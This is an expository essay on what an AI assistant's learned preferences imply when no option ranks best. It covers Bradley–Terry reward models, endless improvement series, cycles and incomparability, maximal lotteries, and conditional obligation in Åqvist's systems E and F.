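# What an agent ought to do when its learned preferences rank no option best

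## Background: rankings, reward models and the idea of a best option

Developers of AI assistants often collect people's judgements about which of two responses is better, fit a scoring function to those judgements, and train the assistant to produce whatever scores highest. The scores rank the assistant's options, and the obvious rule is to choose the one at the top. But some rankings have no top, because every option has a better one above it, so the rule doesn't select an action.

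Suppose an assistant has drafted a report and can revise it any finite number of times before handing it over. It cannot revise forever, because then nobody would receive the report. Each further round of revision raises the report's score, so whatever number of rounds n the assistant chooses, n + 1 would have scored higher.

Two different scorings fit that description. The first is unbounded, with r(n) = n. One round scores 1, ten rounds score 10, and each further round adds 1, without limit. The second is bounded, with r(n) = 1 − 1/n. One round scores 0, two score 0.5, ten score 0.9 and a hundred score 0.99. The scores approach 1 but never reach it, so an assistant that stops after a hundred rounds gives up less than 0.01 compared with any longer revision.

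A real assistant would have a deadline or a computing budget. A limit of 50 rounds would make 50 the best option, and raising the limit to 60 would make it 60. The limit determines the number in both cases, because the ranking only places more rounds above fewer. Leaving out the limit shows what the ranking can determine by itself.

### Orderings and their tops

A preference ordering is a relation that specifies which options are at least as good as which others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) follows the usual practice of treating "at least as good as" as basic and defining the other notions in terms of it. An agent strictly prefers a to b when a is at least as good as b but b is not at least as good as a. For example, it might strictly prefer three rounds of revision to two. It is indifferent between a and b when each is at least as good as the other, as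 with two drafts that earn the same score.

An ordering is transitive if, whenever a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, a is at least as good as c. Five rounds are better than four and four are better than three, so five are better than three. Human preferences are not always transitive. The encyclopedia describes a shopper with circular preferences among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, who prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball.

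An ordering is complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Numbers of revision rounds have a complete ordering. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a person cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Her ordering may be incomplete. If neither outcome is at least as good as the other for her, the two are incomparable rather than tied.

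An option is optimal, or best, if it is at least as good as every other available option. It is maximal if no available option is strictly better, which is a weaker requirement. The economist Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, gives the example of Ashraf, who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Suppose Ashraf takes his reasoning as far as it can go and still finds neither rescue at least as good as the other. Then both options are maximal but neither is optimal. Sen thinks Ashraf can sensibly choose either, and that it is a mistake to treat his deliberation as unfinished because neither is best.

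Every optimal option is maximal, and in a complete ordering every maximal option is also optimal, as Parent (2021) shows in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, a survey of the logic of obligation. (Parent also warns that some writers swap the two terms.) The revision example has a complete ordering, so Sen's advice does not help the assistant. The advice is persuasive for Ashraf, who has two options that nothing beats, but the assistant has no such option because n + 1 rounds are strictly better than n for every n.

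The maximum of a set of scores is the highest score that any option attains. The supremum is the smallest number that no score exceeds, whether or not any option attains it. With a limit of three rounds, the unbounded scores are 1, 2 and 3, so 3 is both the maximum and the supremum. Without a limit, the bounded scores have a supremum of 1 but no maximum, and the unbounded scores have no maximum and no finite supremum.

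Both scorings produce the same preference ordering, in which more rounds are better. Somebody who knew only the ordering could not tell which scoring produced it or whether there was a ceiling. A choice rule that depends on how much better one option is than another therefore needs more information than the ordering provides.

### Training a reward model

The two scorings above are stipulated, but in practice scores come from a reward model, a function trained to score options in a way that fits recorded human preferences. The training data is a set of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a response that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. Comparisons are popular because people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign calibrated scores, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison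 Data?*.

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The predominant one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every option has a hidden strength, a positive number, and that a judge picks a over b with a probability equal to a's share of their combined strength. If a has strength 3 and b has strength 1, the judge picks a three times in four. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r turns this into the usual formula:

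P(a chosen over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 gives about 0.88, and a deficit of 2 gives about 0.12.

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard training procedure. Developers start from a language model and add a small output layer, so that the network returns a single number for a prompt and response instead of text. They score the chosen and rejected responses, subtract the rejected score from the chosen one, and apply the logistic function σ to the difference. This gives the probability of the judge's actual choice under the current scores, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points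 higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, in which case training adjusts the parameters much more. After training on the whole dataset, usually in a single pass to avoid overfitting, the network tends to score preferred responses higher. For InstructGPT, an early and influential case, OpenAI used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

Developers then train the assistant to score highly on the finished reward model, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

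The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. For example, adding 100 to every score in the bounded scoring would make the scores approach 101 instead of 1, and the predictions would stay the same. The height of a ceiling therefore has no effect on the predictions, but whether there is a ceiling does. The table shows this by applying the formula to the revision example, giving the probability that a judge chooses the more heavily revised report.

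| Reports compared | r(n) = n | r(n) = 1 − 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds against 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 11 rounds against 10 | 0.73 | 0.502 |
| 10 rounds against 1 | 0.9999 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 rounds against 1 | practically 1 | 0.73 |

Under the unbounded scoring, enough revision brings the probability that a judge chooses the more revised report arbitrarily close to 1, but under the bounded scoring, more than a quarter of judgements would still favour a report with one round over one with a million. The eleventh round raises the score under both, though a judge would hardly notice the difference under the bounded one.

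A function that gives every option one number makes the learned ordering complete and transitive, whether or not the judges' preferences were, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity and a single scale of reward among the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions, and adds that real preferences often violate them. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the actual choice frequencies. Suppose two thirds of judges prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, with each comparison equally common in the data. The closest fit gives all three options the same score, so nobody could tell from the scores that the majority preferences formed a cycle or that the judges disagreed.

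Partly for this reason, the score is only a stand-in for what people value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The comparisons are also fallible, because judges work under time pressure and may read their instructions differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions that judges also tend to favour a longer response because it looks more helpful, and to reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. In the revision example, if each round also lengthens the report, a reward model that has learned to favour length could keep raising the score after the report has stopped improving.

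Individual taste adds another source of error. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well models predict the preferences of particular users. The strongest model tested, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, did not exceed 76% accuracy in any subject area, and one small reward model scored 48.5% on art and entertainment. A model trained on pooled judgements has little information about a single user's tastes, so these figures are weaker evidence of errors on matters where most people agree. How far such errors grow when an assistant searches hard for a high score is a separate empirical question. The logical difficulty in the revision example would remain even if the score were perfect.

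### From a ranking to a duty

A ranking shows only which options are better than others, so we need a further principle to derive what an agent ought to do. The everyday version is "do your best", which *Optimization and Beyond* (2024), a paper on rational choice, presents as plausible to people of otherwise quite different persuasions. Logicians have a more exact version, which Parent traces to work by Danielsson and Hansson in the late 1960s. In that tradition, something is obligatory under given circumstances when it holds in all the best possibilities those circumstances allow. For an agent with a set of options, this means the agent ought to do whatever all its best options have in common.

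With a limit of five rounds, this best-worlds rule works well. Five rounds is the only best option, so the assistant ought to revise five times. It also ought to revise at least twice, because that is true in the best option too. The rule also handles ties. Suppose the fifth round changes nothing, so that four rounds and five share the top score. Both best options include at least four rounds, so the assistant ought to do at least four. Under the companion rule for permission, something is permitted if it holds in at least one best option, so the assistant may stop at four or add a fifth.

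Without the limit, the phrase "all its best options" refers to nothing, so the rule, read literally, makes every course of action obligatory, including incompatible ones. The rule tacitly assumes that a best option exists. Many logicians who use the rule state this assumption as a separate condition, called the limit assumption. Parent distinguishes several versions of it and notes that the philosopher David Lewis was among those who objected to it.

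The assistant has no best option even though its preferences are transitive and complete, and every comparison between two numbers of rounds has a definite and correct answer. This can happen only when the set of options is infinite. *Optimization and Beyond* deals with finite sets, and explains that an agent without a best option there must have preferences that run in a circle or leave some pair unranked. The assistant lacks a best option because the series of improvements never ends, so neither more human judgements nor a more accurate reward model would help.

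The assistant still has to hand over a report after some number of rounds. It could stop after one round, stop after a thousand, or draw the number at random, but the ordering ranks another option above each of these choices. Is there a number of rounds, or a way of choosing one, that the assistant ought to adopt anyway? If so, does it follow from the ordering alone, or does someone have to add something to the ordering?

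## How a learned ordering can lack a best option

The revision example has no best option because its improvements never end. An ordering of only two or three options can also lack a best one if it leaves some of them unranked or ranks them in a circle. Distinguishing these cases helps because a remedy that works for a circle may not work for an endless series.

### Four routes

The two scorings in the revision example show two of the ways an ordering can lack a best option. Under the unbounded scoring, the assistant cannot get close to the top, because stopping after a million rounds earns a million points less than stopping after two million. But if the scoring is bounded, it can get as close to the upper limit as it likes without reaching it.

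Even two options can lack a best one if they are incomparable. Suppose developers train one reward model on judgements of accuracy and another on judgements of clarity, and count one report as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both. Report A scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, while report B scores 6 and 8. Neither report is at least as good as the other, so neither is optimal, but both are maximal because neither is ranked below the other. A single reward model cannot produce this result, since it gives each report one number.

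An ordering can also combine an endless series with incomparability. Parent, in *Maximality vs. Optimality in Dyadic Deontic Logic*, describes an ascending chain plus one option that is incomparable with everything in the chain. In the revision example, that option might be passing the draft to a human editor. If nobody can rank this against any number of rounds of revision, it is the only maximal option. Under a rule of choosing a maximal option, every draft would then go to the editor, although nobody has judged that better than even one round of revision.

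The remaining way an ordering can lack a best option is by containing a cycle. Suppose three judges rank reports a, b and c. The first ranks them a > b > c, the second b > c > a, and the third c > a > b. Each judge is consistent, but a two-to-one majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. This is the Condorcet paradox. Every report loses to another, so none is even maximal.

### What guarantees a best option

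A finite set with a complete and transitive ordering always has a best option. An agent can find one by starting with any option, comparing it with the next, keeping whichever is at least as good as the other, and repeating until none remain. Completeness ensures that every comparison has a result. Transitivity ensures that the final option is at least as good as all the discarded ones, including those it was never directly compared with.

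For infinite sets, the existence of a best option is usually guaranteed by the extreme value theorem: a continuous score on a compact set attains a maximum. A set of points on a line is compact if it lies within finite bounds and includes every point that its members approach. A score is continuous if, whenever options approach a limit, their scores approach the limit's score.

The revision example fails this test. We can place the option of n rounds at the point 1/n, so that one round is at 1, two rounds are at 0.5 and a hundred are at 0.01. The points get arbitrarily close to 0, but no finite number of rounds is at 0, so the set is not compact. Adding the point 0 would make it compact. That point would have to represent revising forever, and since nobody would ever receive the report, we can give it a score of 0. The bounded scores then rise towards 1 as the points approach 0, but the score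 at 0 itself is 0, so the score is not continuous and there is still no maximum. If the added point instead represented a finished report with a score of 1, it would be the best option. Adding such a point would not help with the unbounded scoring, because those scores grow past any finite number we might assign to it.

A score doesn't have to be continuous to have a maximum on a compact set. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) uses a weaker condition, upper semicontinuity, which also guarantees a maximum. It allows the score to jump up at a limit but not to drop there.

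| Route | Example | Maximal options | Optimal options | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | r(n) = n | none | none | the set is neither finite nor compact |
| Ceiling never reached | r(n) = 1 − 1/n | none | none | the set is neither finite nor compact |
| Incomparable options | reports A and B | both | none | completeness |
| Cycle | a over b, b over c, c over a | none | none | transitivity |

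These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the report started getting worse after twelve rounds, twelve rounds would be the best of infinitely many options.

### Why training can push scores towards infinity

So far the scores have been given in advance. When developers fit them to data, they may be able to keep improving the scores forever.

Suppose judges compare a and b many times and choose a every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that choice is σ(d), where σ is the logistic function and d is a's score minus b's. This probability is below 1 for every finite d. The training loss per comparison is 0.69 at d = 0, 0.13 at d = 2, 0.007 at d = 5 and 0.00005 at d = 10. Increasing d always lowers the loss, which approaches 0 without reaching it, so no finite scores fit the data best.

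Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that if *a* wins every comparison, the model can match that preference only by giving *a* an infinite lead. A single dissenting judgement makes the best-fitting lead finite. It is about 2.2 if *a* wins 9 comparisons out of 10, and about 4.6 if it wins 99 out of 100.

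Small samples make unanimous results likely even when people disagree. If four out of five judges prefer a, there is about an even chance that three comparisons will all favor a. If they do, the fitted lead is infinite, although the true lead is only about 1.4.

The mathematician Ford found the general condition for finite scores in 1957. However one divides the options into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. A player who has won at least once and never lost fails this condition, and *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) notes that such a player's fitted strength grows without limit. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an equivalent condition, that a path of recorded wins leads from every option to every other. So finite scores require at least a few upsets in the data. *Generalized Results for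 the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes earlier work showing that the condition is likely to hold when there are many comparisons and the options do not differ too much in strength.

Suppose judges compare reports with one, two and three rounds of revision, and always choose the more revised one. Ford's condition fails, because the three-round report never loses. The fitted order is still correct, and three rounds is the best of the three options. But the sizes of the gaps between scores depend on when training stops, so a developer cannot tell from this data whether each further round would keep adding a point or the scores would level off below a ceiling.

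Divergence can also rank the wrong option first. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three options with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The data contains a thousand comparisons between options 1 and 2, but only one between options 1 and 3. Whichever option wins that single comparison gets an infinite fitted lead over the other, and option 3 wins with probability 0.27. If it does, an assistant trained on the fitted scores learns to choose option 3, even though its true score is 0. Zhu and colleagues reduce the influence of rarely compared pairs by replacing the recorded choices during training with a blend of the data and the model's own predictions.

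The penalty for drifting from the starting model offers only limited protection. If the penalty has strength τ, an optimally trained assistant multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/τ), where r is the response's score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two responses were equally likely at the start, τ is 1 and their scores differ by 10, the lower-scoring response ends up with a probability of about 0.00005. Making the penalty ten times stronger raises that to 0.27, but a gap of 100 brings it back to 0.00005. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that with an infinite gap the probability is 0 at any penalty strength.

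They also explain that standard reward models avoid this in practice because developers regularise them, which keeps the fitted scores finite and means the penalty still has some effect. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model, loses that protection. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) later builds it into the loss itself by adding a term that grows as a predicted probability nears 1. It proves that the resulting loss has a single minimum, with the probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the fitting problem has a best answer. Where the judges were unanimous, though, the added term determines the size of the gap between scores, since fitting the comparisons alone would make it larger.

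### Decisions that take many steps

Assistants often make a series of decisions, and a standard model of this is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, which earns a reward and determines the probability of each possible next state. A policy specifies what to do in each state. Later rewards often count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor below 1.

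An optimal policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions and future rewards are discounted. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) outlines the proof of a stronger result, that a single policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* proves a counterpart of the extreme value theorem for infinite processes with discounting. In these processes, an optimal policy exists if the actions available in each state form a compact set, the reward is bounded and upper semicontinuous, and the transitions and the sets of actions satisfy similar continuity conditions.

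The revision example becomes a decision process if the assistant decides after each round whether to continue or hand over the report. Each state is a number of completed rounds, with two available actions. Suppose handing over after n rounds earns 1 − 1/n and never handing over earns nothing. Without discounting, no policy is optimal, because handing over one round later always earns more.

With discounting, there is a best policy. If every round multiplies the reward by 0.9, stopping after n rounds is worth 0.9ⁿ × (1 − 1/n), which is highest at four rounds. With a factor of 0.99, ten and eleven rounds tie for best, and with 0.999 the best number is 32. The best number keeps growing as the factor approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. If waiting has a real downside that the discount factor measures, discounting is a sensible way to choose the number of rounds, but the ordering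 of reports contains no information about that downside.

When no strategy is optimal, theorists look for a nearly optimal one. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) defines a strategy as ε-optimal if no other strategy does better by more than ε from any starting state. Under the bounded scoring without discounting, handing over as soon as at least 100 rounds are complete is ε-optimal for ε = 0.01. Under the unbounded scoring, no strategy is ε-optimal for any finite ε.

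If the supremum is finite, some strategy comes within any chosen distance of it from a given starting point, but that strategy may be complicated. *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) studies processes with countably infinitely many states and goals that depend on which states keep recurring. Optimal strategies may not exist there, and those that do may need infinite memory, but nearly optimal ones need only a count of the steps so far and one extra bit of memory. The situation is worse for some problems with undiscounted, non-negative rewards. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (2024), a critique of Blackwell's work on these problems, describes his example in which no plan of the kind his earlier results guarantee under discounting is nearly optimal.

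### The objection that real systems have finitely many outputs

A language model builds responses from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and stops at some maximum length, so it has finitely many possible responses. Work on preference learning often assumes this. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues assume a finite set of responses, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) takes the options to be all responses up to a maximum length. Since a reward model ranks these responses completely and transitively, at least one must be best, and there can be no endless series of better ones.

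The argument is valid, and an assistant with a single reward model and a fixed maximum response length does have a best response. The argument rules out an endless series of responses, but not cycles or incomparability, which need only two or three options.

One reply is that the set is too large to search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000, there are about 10^4,699 full-length responses, and the assistant can score only a tiny sample. This makes the best response hard to find, but it doesn't by itself show that none exists.

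Even when a best response exists, there may be no best number of draws in the search for it. Suppose the assistant draws responses at random, scores them and hands over the highest-scoring one. If each draw has a 1% chance of producing the best response, a hundred draws will find it with probability 0.63 and five hundred with probability 0.993. Another draw always raises the probability, which never reaches 1, so no number of draws is best. Checking every response would guarantee finding the best one, but there are too many to check. In practice each draw takes time and money, and counting these would usually settle how many draws to make. The reward model scores only the finished response, so somebody has to account for the time and money separately.

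The other reply is that the best option changes whenever the cap changes, as in the revision example. How much this matters depends on where the cap comes from. If a client needs the report by noon and only 50 rounds fit into the morning, the limit is a fact about the situation and the assistant should do 50. If a developer chooses the cap, the developer has no best option either, because the ordering ranks a cap of 60 above 50, 70 above 60, and so on without end.

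This reply also depends on the ordering continuing to favour more revision. If the report got worse after twelve rounds, raising the cap from 50 to 60 would not change the best option, and the finite-outputs objection would succeed completely. Developers could test this by raising the cap and checking whether the top-scoring response changes. The size of the change also matters, because moving from 50 rounds to 60 adds ten points under the unbounded scoring but only about 0.003 under the bounded scoring. A developer using the bounded scoring would therefore lose almost nothing by choosing the lower cap.

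Computers also store scores with limited precision. If a computer rounded the bounded scores to three decimal places, every option of 2,000 rounds or more would score 1 and tie for best. With four decimal places, the tie would start at 20,000 rounds. As with the cap, an engineering choice creates the best options and determines which they are.

The finite-outputs objection is therefore correct that a given system has a best response. But it is a much weaker justification for choosing that response when the response is best only because of where somebody set the limit.

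### Cycles and the transitive closure

Limiting the number of options does not rule out a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if there are no ties, a reward model can agree with every majority preference exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. Agreement requires only that the response a majority prefers score higher, by any amount. If there is no cycle, the responses can be ranked and given scores in that order. A cycle makes this impossible because a would have to score higher than b, b higher than c, and c higher than a.

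The Bradley–Terry model must also match the sizes of the majorities. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) shows why the model fails on a symmetric cycle, where the three majorities are equal. To match them, the three score differences around the cycle must also be equal. These differences add up to 0 because the cycle ends where it began, so each difference is 0 and the model predicts an even split instead of a two-thirds majority.

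Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three responses produce a cycle. As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. A cycle does not always rule out a best option, though. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them by a small majority. Such a response is called a Condorcet winner, and the choice depends on whether one exists.

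Condorcet winners also become rarer as the number of responses n grows. With three judges, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it. These results assume that judges draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, in which no response is overwhelmingly stronger than another. This is plausible for many similar drafts of one report but much less so for a mix of good answers and obvious nonsense.

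Cycles do occur in other kinds of data, but this evidence doesn't show how common they are among human judgements of responses. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures of accuracy and efficiency as voters ranking language models on each subject of a knowledge test. It found widespread cycles when the two kinds of measure were combined, though its standard was generous: it counted a subject as cyclic if any three of the six measures produced a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examined cycles in language models' own choices and found that a mixture of several consistent orderings can account for them. In such cases, it may be better to separate the orderings than to look for a best option in their combination.

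A model that takes two responses as input, instead of scoring each one alone, can represent a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built artificial data from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Three responses formed a cycle because each pair was compared on a different quality, and a fourth response beat all three. The trained models first went from 50% to 75% accuracy by learning that the fourth response wins, then to 100% by learning the cycle. One model with only a two-dimensional representation failed to learn the cycle. Even an accurate model of a cycle doesn't determine which response in it an agent should choose.

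One remedy is to replace the ordering with its transitive closure, which Parent reports that Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2009. In the closure, x counts as at least as good as y if a chain of options leads from x to y and each option in it is at least as good as the next. In the three-report cycle, a chain leads from every report to every other, so all three become equally good. If a fourth report d loses to each of them, no chain leads from d to the others, so d still ranks below them. The assistant may then choose a, b or c, but not d.

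The essay *Rational choice* lends this some support by arguing that even one person's cyclic preferences can be rational. In its example, an agent accepts one unit of pain for two dollars, and then a second unit for two more, but refuses two units for four dollars. The essay counts choices as rational if no sequence of them leads to an outcome the agent would have rejected had all the outcomes been on offer. Suppose the agent, offered all three outcomes together, would accept any of them: no pain and no money, one unit for two dollars, or two units for four. It then passes the test for sequences that end in one of these outcomes, even though it will always prefer another of them to the one it gets.

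The transitive closure ignores the sizes of majorities, so it treats a cycle of 51% majorities like a cycle of 99% majorities. It also cannot help with the revision example, because that ordering is already transitive and its closure is the same ordering, with n + 1 rounds still strictly better than n.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A different remedy for cycles lets the assistant choose at random. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then look for a policy π, here a way of drawing responses at random, that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent π′:

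π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)].

P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The formula describes a game between two policies, won by the one whose response is preferred. If there are finitely many responses, John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a solution that no opponent beats more than half the time. If both sides use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing policy alone. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this solution matches an older idea from voting theory, the maximal lottery, a lottery over options that no other lottery beats on average.

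In the three-report cycle, each report wins two thirds of its comparisons against one rival and one third against the other. A report compared with a copy of itself counts as winning half the time.

| Policy | Against a | Against b | Against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Always b | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Always c | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| One third each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The one-third lottery wins exactly half the time against a, since (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 1/2, and likewise against b and c, so no mixture of the three can beat it more than half the time. Any other lottery loses more than half the time to at least one of the three. A lottery with probabilities p(a), p(b) and p(c) loses to c more than half the time if p(a) is greater than p(b), because c beats a and loses to b. Avoiding this requires p(a) ≤ p(b). The same reasoning for a and b requires p(b) ≤ p(c) and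 p(c) ≤ p(a). Only equal probabilities meet all three requirements.

The lottery also changes smoothly with small changes in the population. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. If one type is slightly less common than the others, a policy that maximises a fitted reward always picks the same response, and a tiny shift the other way makes it switch to a different one. The equilibrium lottery shifts only slightly, for example to 34%, 34% and 32%.

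Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour. They used 2,048 artificial comparisons from a population with cyclic preferences. The model given standard training on a reward model always answered green, while the one trained with an algorithm based on the preference game gave each colour about a third of the time. In another population, three people out of five preferred blue to red and red to green, while the other two preferred red to green and green to blue. Blue was the Condorcet winner because a majority preferred it to each of the other colours. The reward-trained model chose red, and the model trained with the preference-game algorithm chose blue. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but it used only one prompt and three one-word answers, so it doesn't show how well the mechanism works on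 ordinary requests.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when one response beats all the others (a Condorcet winner). Otherwise, it is a lottery over at least three responses. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. That equilibrium depends on both the preferences and the reference model.

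A maximal lottery gives the assistant a way of choosing among the reports that nobody can improve on before the draw, using only the recorded preferences. It does not make any report best, because whichever one the assistant draws, two thirds of people would have preferred another. The lottery is a reasonable answer to a cycle, but the endless series remains the harder case.

Choosing the number of revision rounds by lottery does not produce a best option if judges always prefer the more revised report. Two policies competing for the judges' approval are then playing a game in which each player names a whole number and the larger number wins. A player who draws evenly from 1 to 100 always loses to an opponent who names 101. A lottery over all the whole numbers can also be beaten. If it gives 1 a probability of one half, 2 a quarter, 3 an eighth and so on, an opponent who names 8 wins 127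 times out of 128, and larger numbers win more often still.

The same holds for every lottery. Its probabilities add up to 1, so very little probability lies beyond a large enough number. An opponent can name such a number and push the lottery's chance of winning as close to 0 as it likes. The formula for π* therefore gives every lottery the same guarantee, 0, and does not select one. Von Neumann's theorem does not apply, because it requires finitely many options.

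There is still no equilibrium when the judges are less decisive. Under the Bradley–Terry probabilities for either scoring, adding one round to every number that a lottery might draw improves its chances against any opponent, so the shifted lottery beats the original more than half the time. Under the unbounded scoring, an opponent that chooses a large enough number can still win almost every comparison. Under the bounded scoring, an assistant that always revises 1,000 times loses to every assistant that revises more, but no opponent wins more than 50.03% of the comparisons.

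## What "ought" says when nothing is best

Under the best-worlds rule, an agent ought to do whatever all its best options have in common. Logicians developed the rule mainly for conditional duties, which depend on the circumstances. The conditional form shows more exactly when the rule fails.

### Duties that depend on a condition

Lewis (2000), in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy*, begins an article first published in 1974 with the example of a robbery. Nobody ought to rob you, so it also ought not to happen that somebody robs you and somebody else then helps you. But given that somebody has robbed you, you ought to get help. The robbery rules out the best possibilities, and you get help in the best of those that remain.

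Logicians write O(B/A) for "it ought to be that B, given A" and P(B/A) for "B is permitted, given A". Under Bengt Hansson's 1969 rule, O(B/A) is true when B holds in all the best possibilities in which A holds, and P(B/A) is true when B holds in at least one of them. B is therefore permitted exactly when its opposite is not obligatory.

Parent illustrates the rule with a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them, and if he stays at home, he ought not to tell them he is coming. Suppose the best possibility is that he goes and tells them, the worst is that he tells them but doesn't go, and the other two rank in between. He goes in the best possibility, so he ought to go. If he stays at home, the best remaining possibility is that he doesn't tell them, so he ought not to. So a duty can hold in general but lapse under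 a particular condition.

The same happens in the revision example with a limit of five rounds. The assistant ought to revise five times, but if it will revise at most three times, that duty no longer applies and it ought to revise three times.

### How the best-worlds rule collapses

When no possibility is best, the rule makes everything obligatory. The statement "B holds in all the best possibilities" is false only if some best possibility lacks B. If there are no best possibilities, the statement is therefore true whatever B is.

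For example, the assistant ought to stop after exactly seven rounds, ought not to, and ought to both stop and not stop then, which is a contradiction. Yet nothing is permitted, because permission requires at least one best possibility.

Everything becomes obligatory only under conditions that leave no best possibility. Given that the assistant does at most 50 rounds, it ought to do 50, whether or not there is a best number overall. But given that it does at least ten rounds, or an even number, everything is obligatory.

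An obvious repair is to add that nothing is obligatory unless a best possibility exists. The assistant would then have no duties, not even a duty to hand over a report, although it does that in every one of its options. Lewis considers a similar choice for impossible conditions, asking whether everything or nothing is obligatory given that 0 = 1. He decides that nothing is, and shows how to define either convention in terms of the other. Little depends on the choice when the condition is impossible. But the assistant can revise a report a finite number of times, and people want to know how many times it ought to.

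When options are incomparable, what an agent ought to do depends on whether "best" means optimal or maximal. The accurate report A and the clear report B are both maximal, but neither is optimal. If "best" means optimal, everything is obligatory. If it means maximal, the assistant ought to do whatever the two options have in common, such as handing over one of the reports. Parent notes that logicians have used both readings, and that Hansson chose the maximal one. In a cycle of three reports, or an endless series of improvements, the rule makes everything obligatory on either reading.

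### The axiom that separates systems E and F

One axiom excludes the collapse. If A is possible and B is obligatory given A, then B is permitted given A:

◇A → (O(B/A) → P(B/A)).

The diamond means "it is possible that". Logicians call the axiom D*. B is permitted exactly when its opposite is not obligatory, so the axiom rules out conflicting duties under any possible condition.

Parent's *Completeness of Åqvist's Systems E and F* gives a short proof that the axiom holds whenever every possible condition has a best case. Suppose A is possible and B is obligatory given A. Then there is at least one best case where A holds. B holds in every such case because it is obligatory given A, so B holds in at least one of them and is therefore permitted given A.

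If revision has no limit, the proof fails at the step that establishes a best possibility, and the axiom fails too. For example, it is possible for the assistant to hand over the report after some finite number of rounds. Given that it does so, stopping after exactly seven rounds is obligatory but not permitted.

The logician Lennart Åqvist devised two systems of conditional obligation, E and F, which differ only in that F adds the axiom D*. System E contains principles that hold even when nothing is best. For example, A is always obligatory given A, and if both B and "if B then C" are obligatory, so is C.

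Åqvist left open whether these systems prove exactly the right statements, and Parent showed in 2014 that they do. A statement is provable in E exactly when it is true under the best-worlds rule for every preference ordering. It is provable in F exactly when it is true for every ordering in which each possible condition has a best case. Both results hold whether "best" means optimal or maximal, provided it means the same thing throughout. D* is false for the ordering in the revision example, so it does not follow from the axioms of E.

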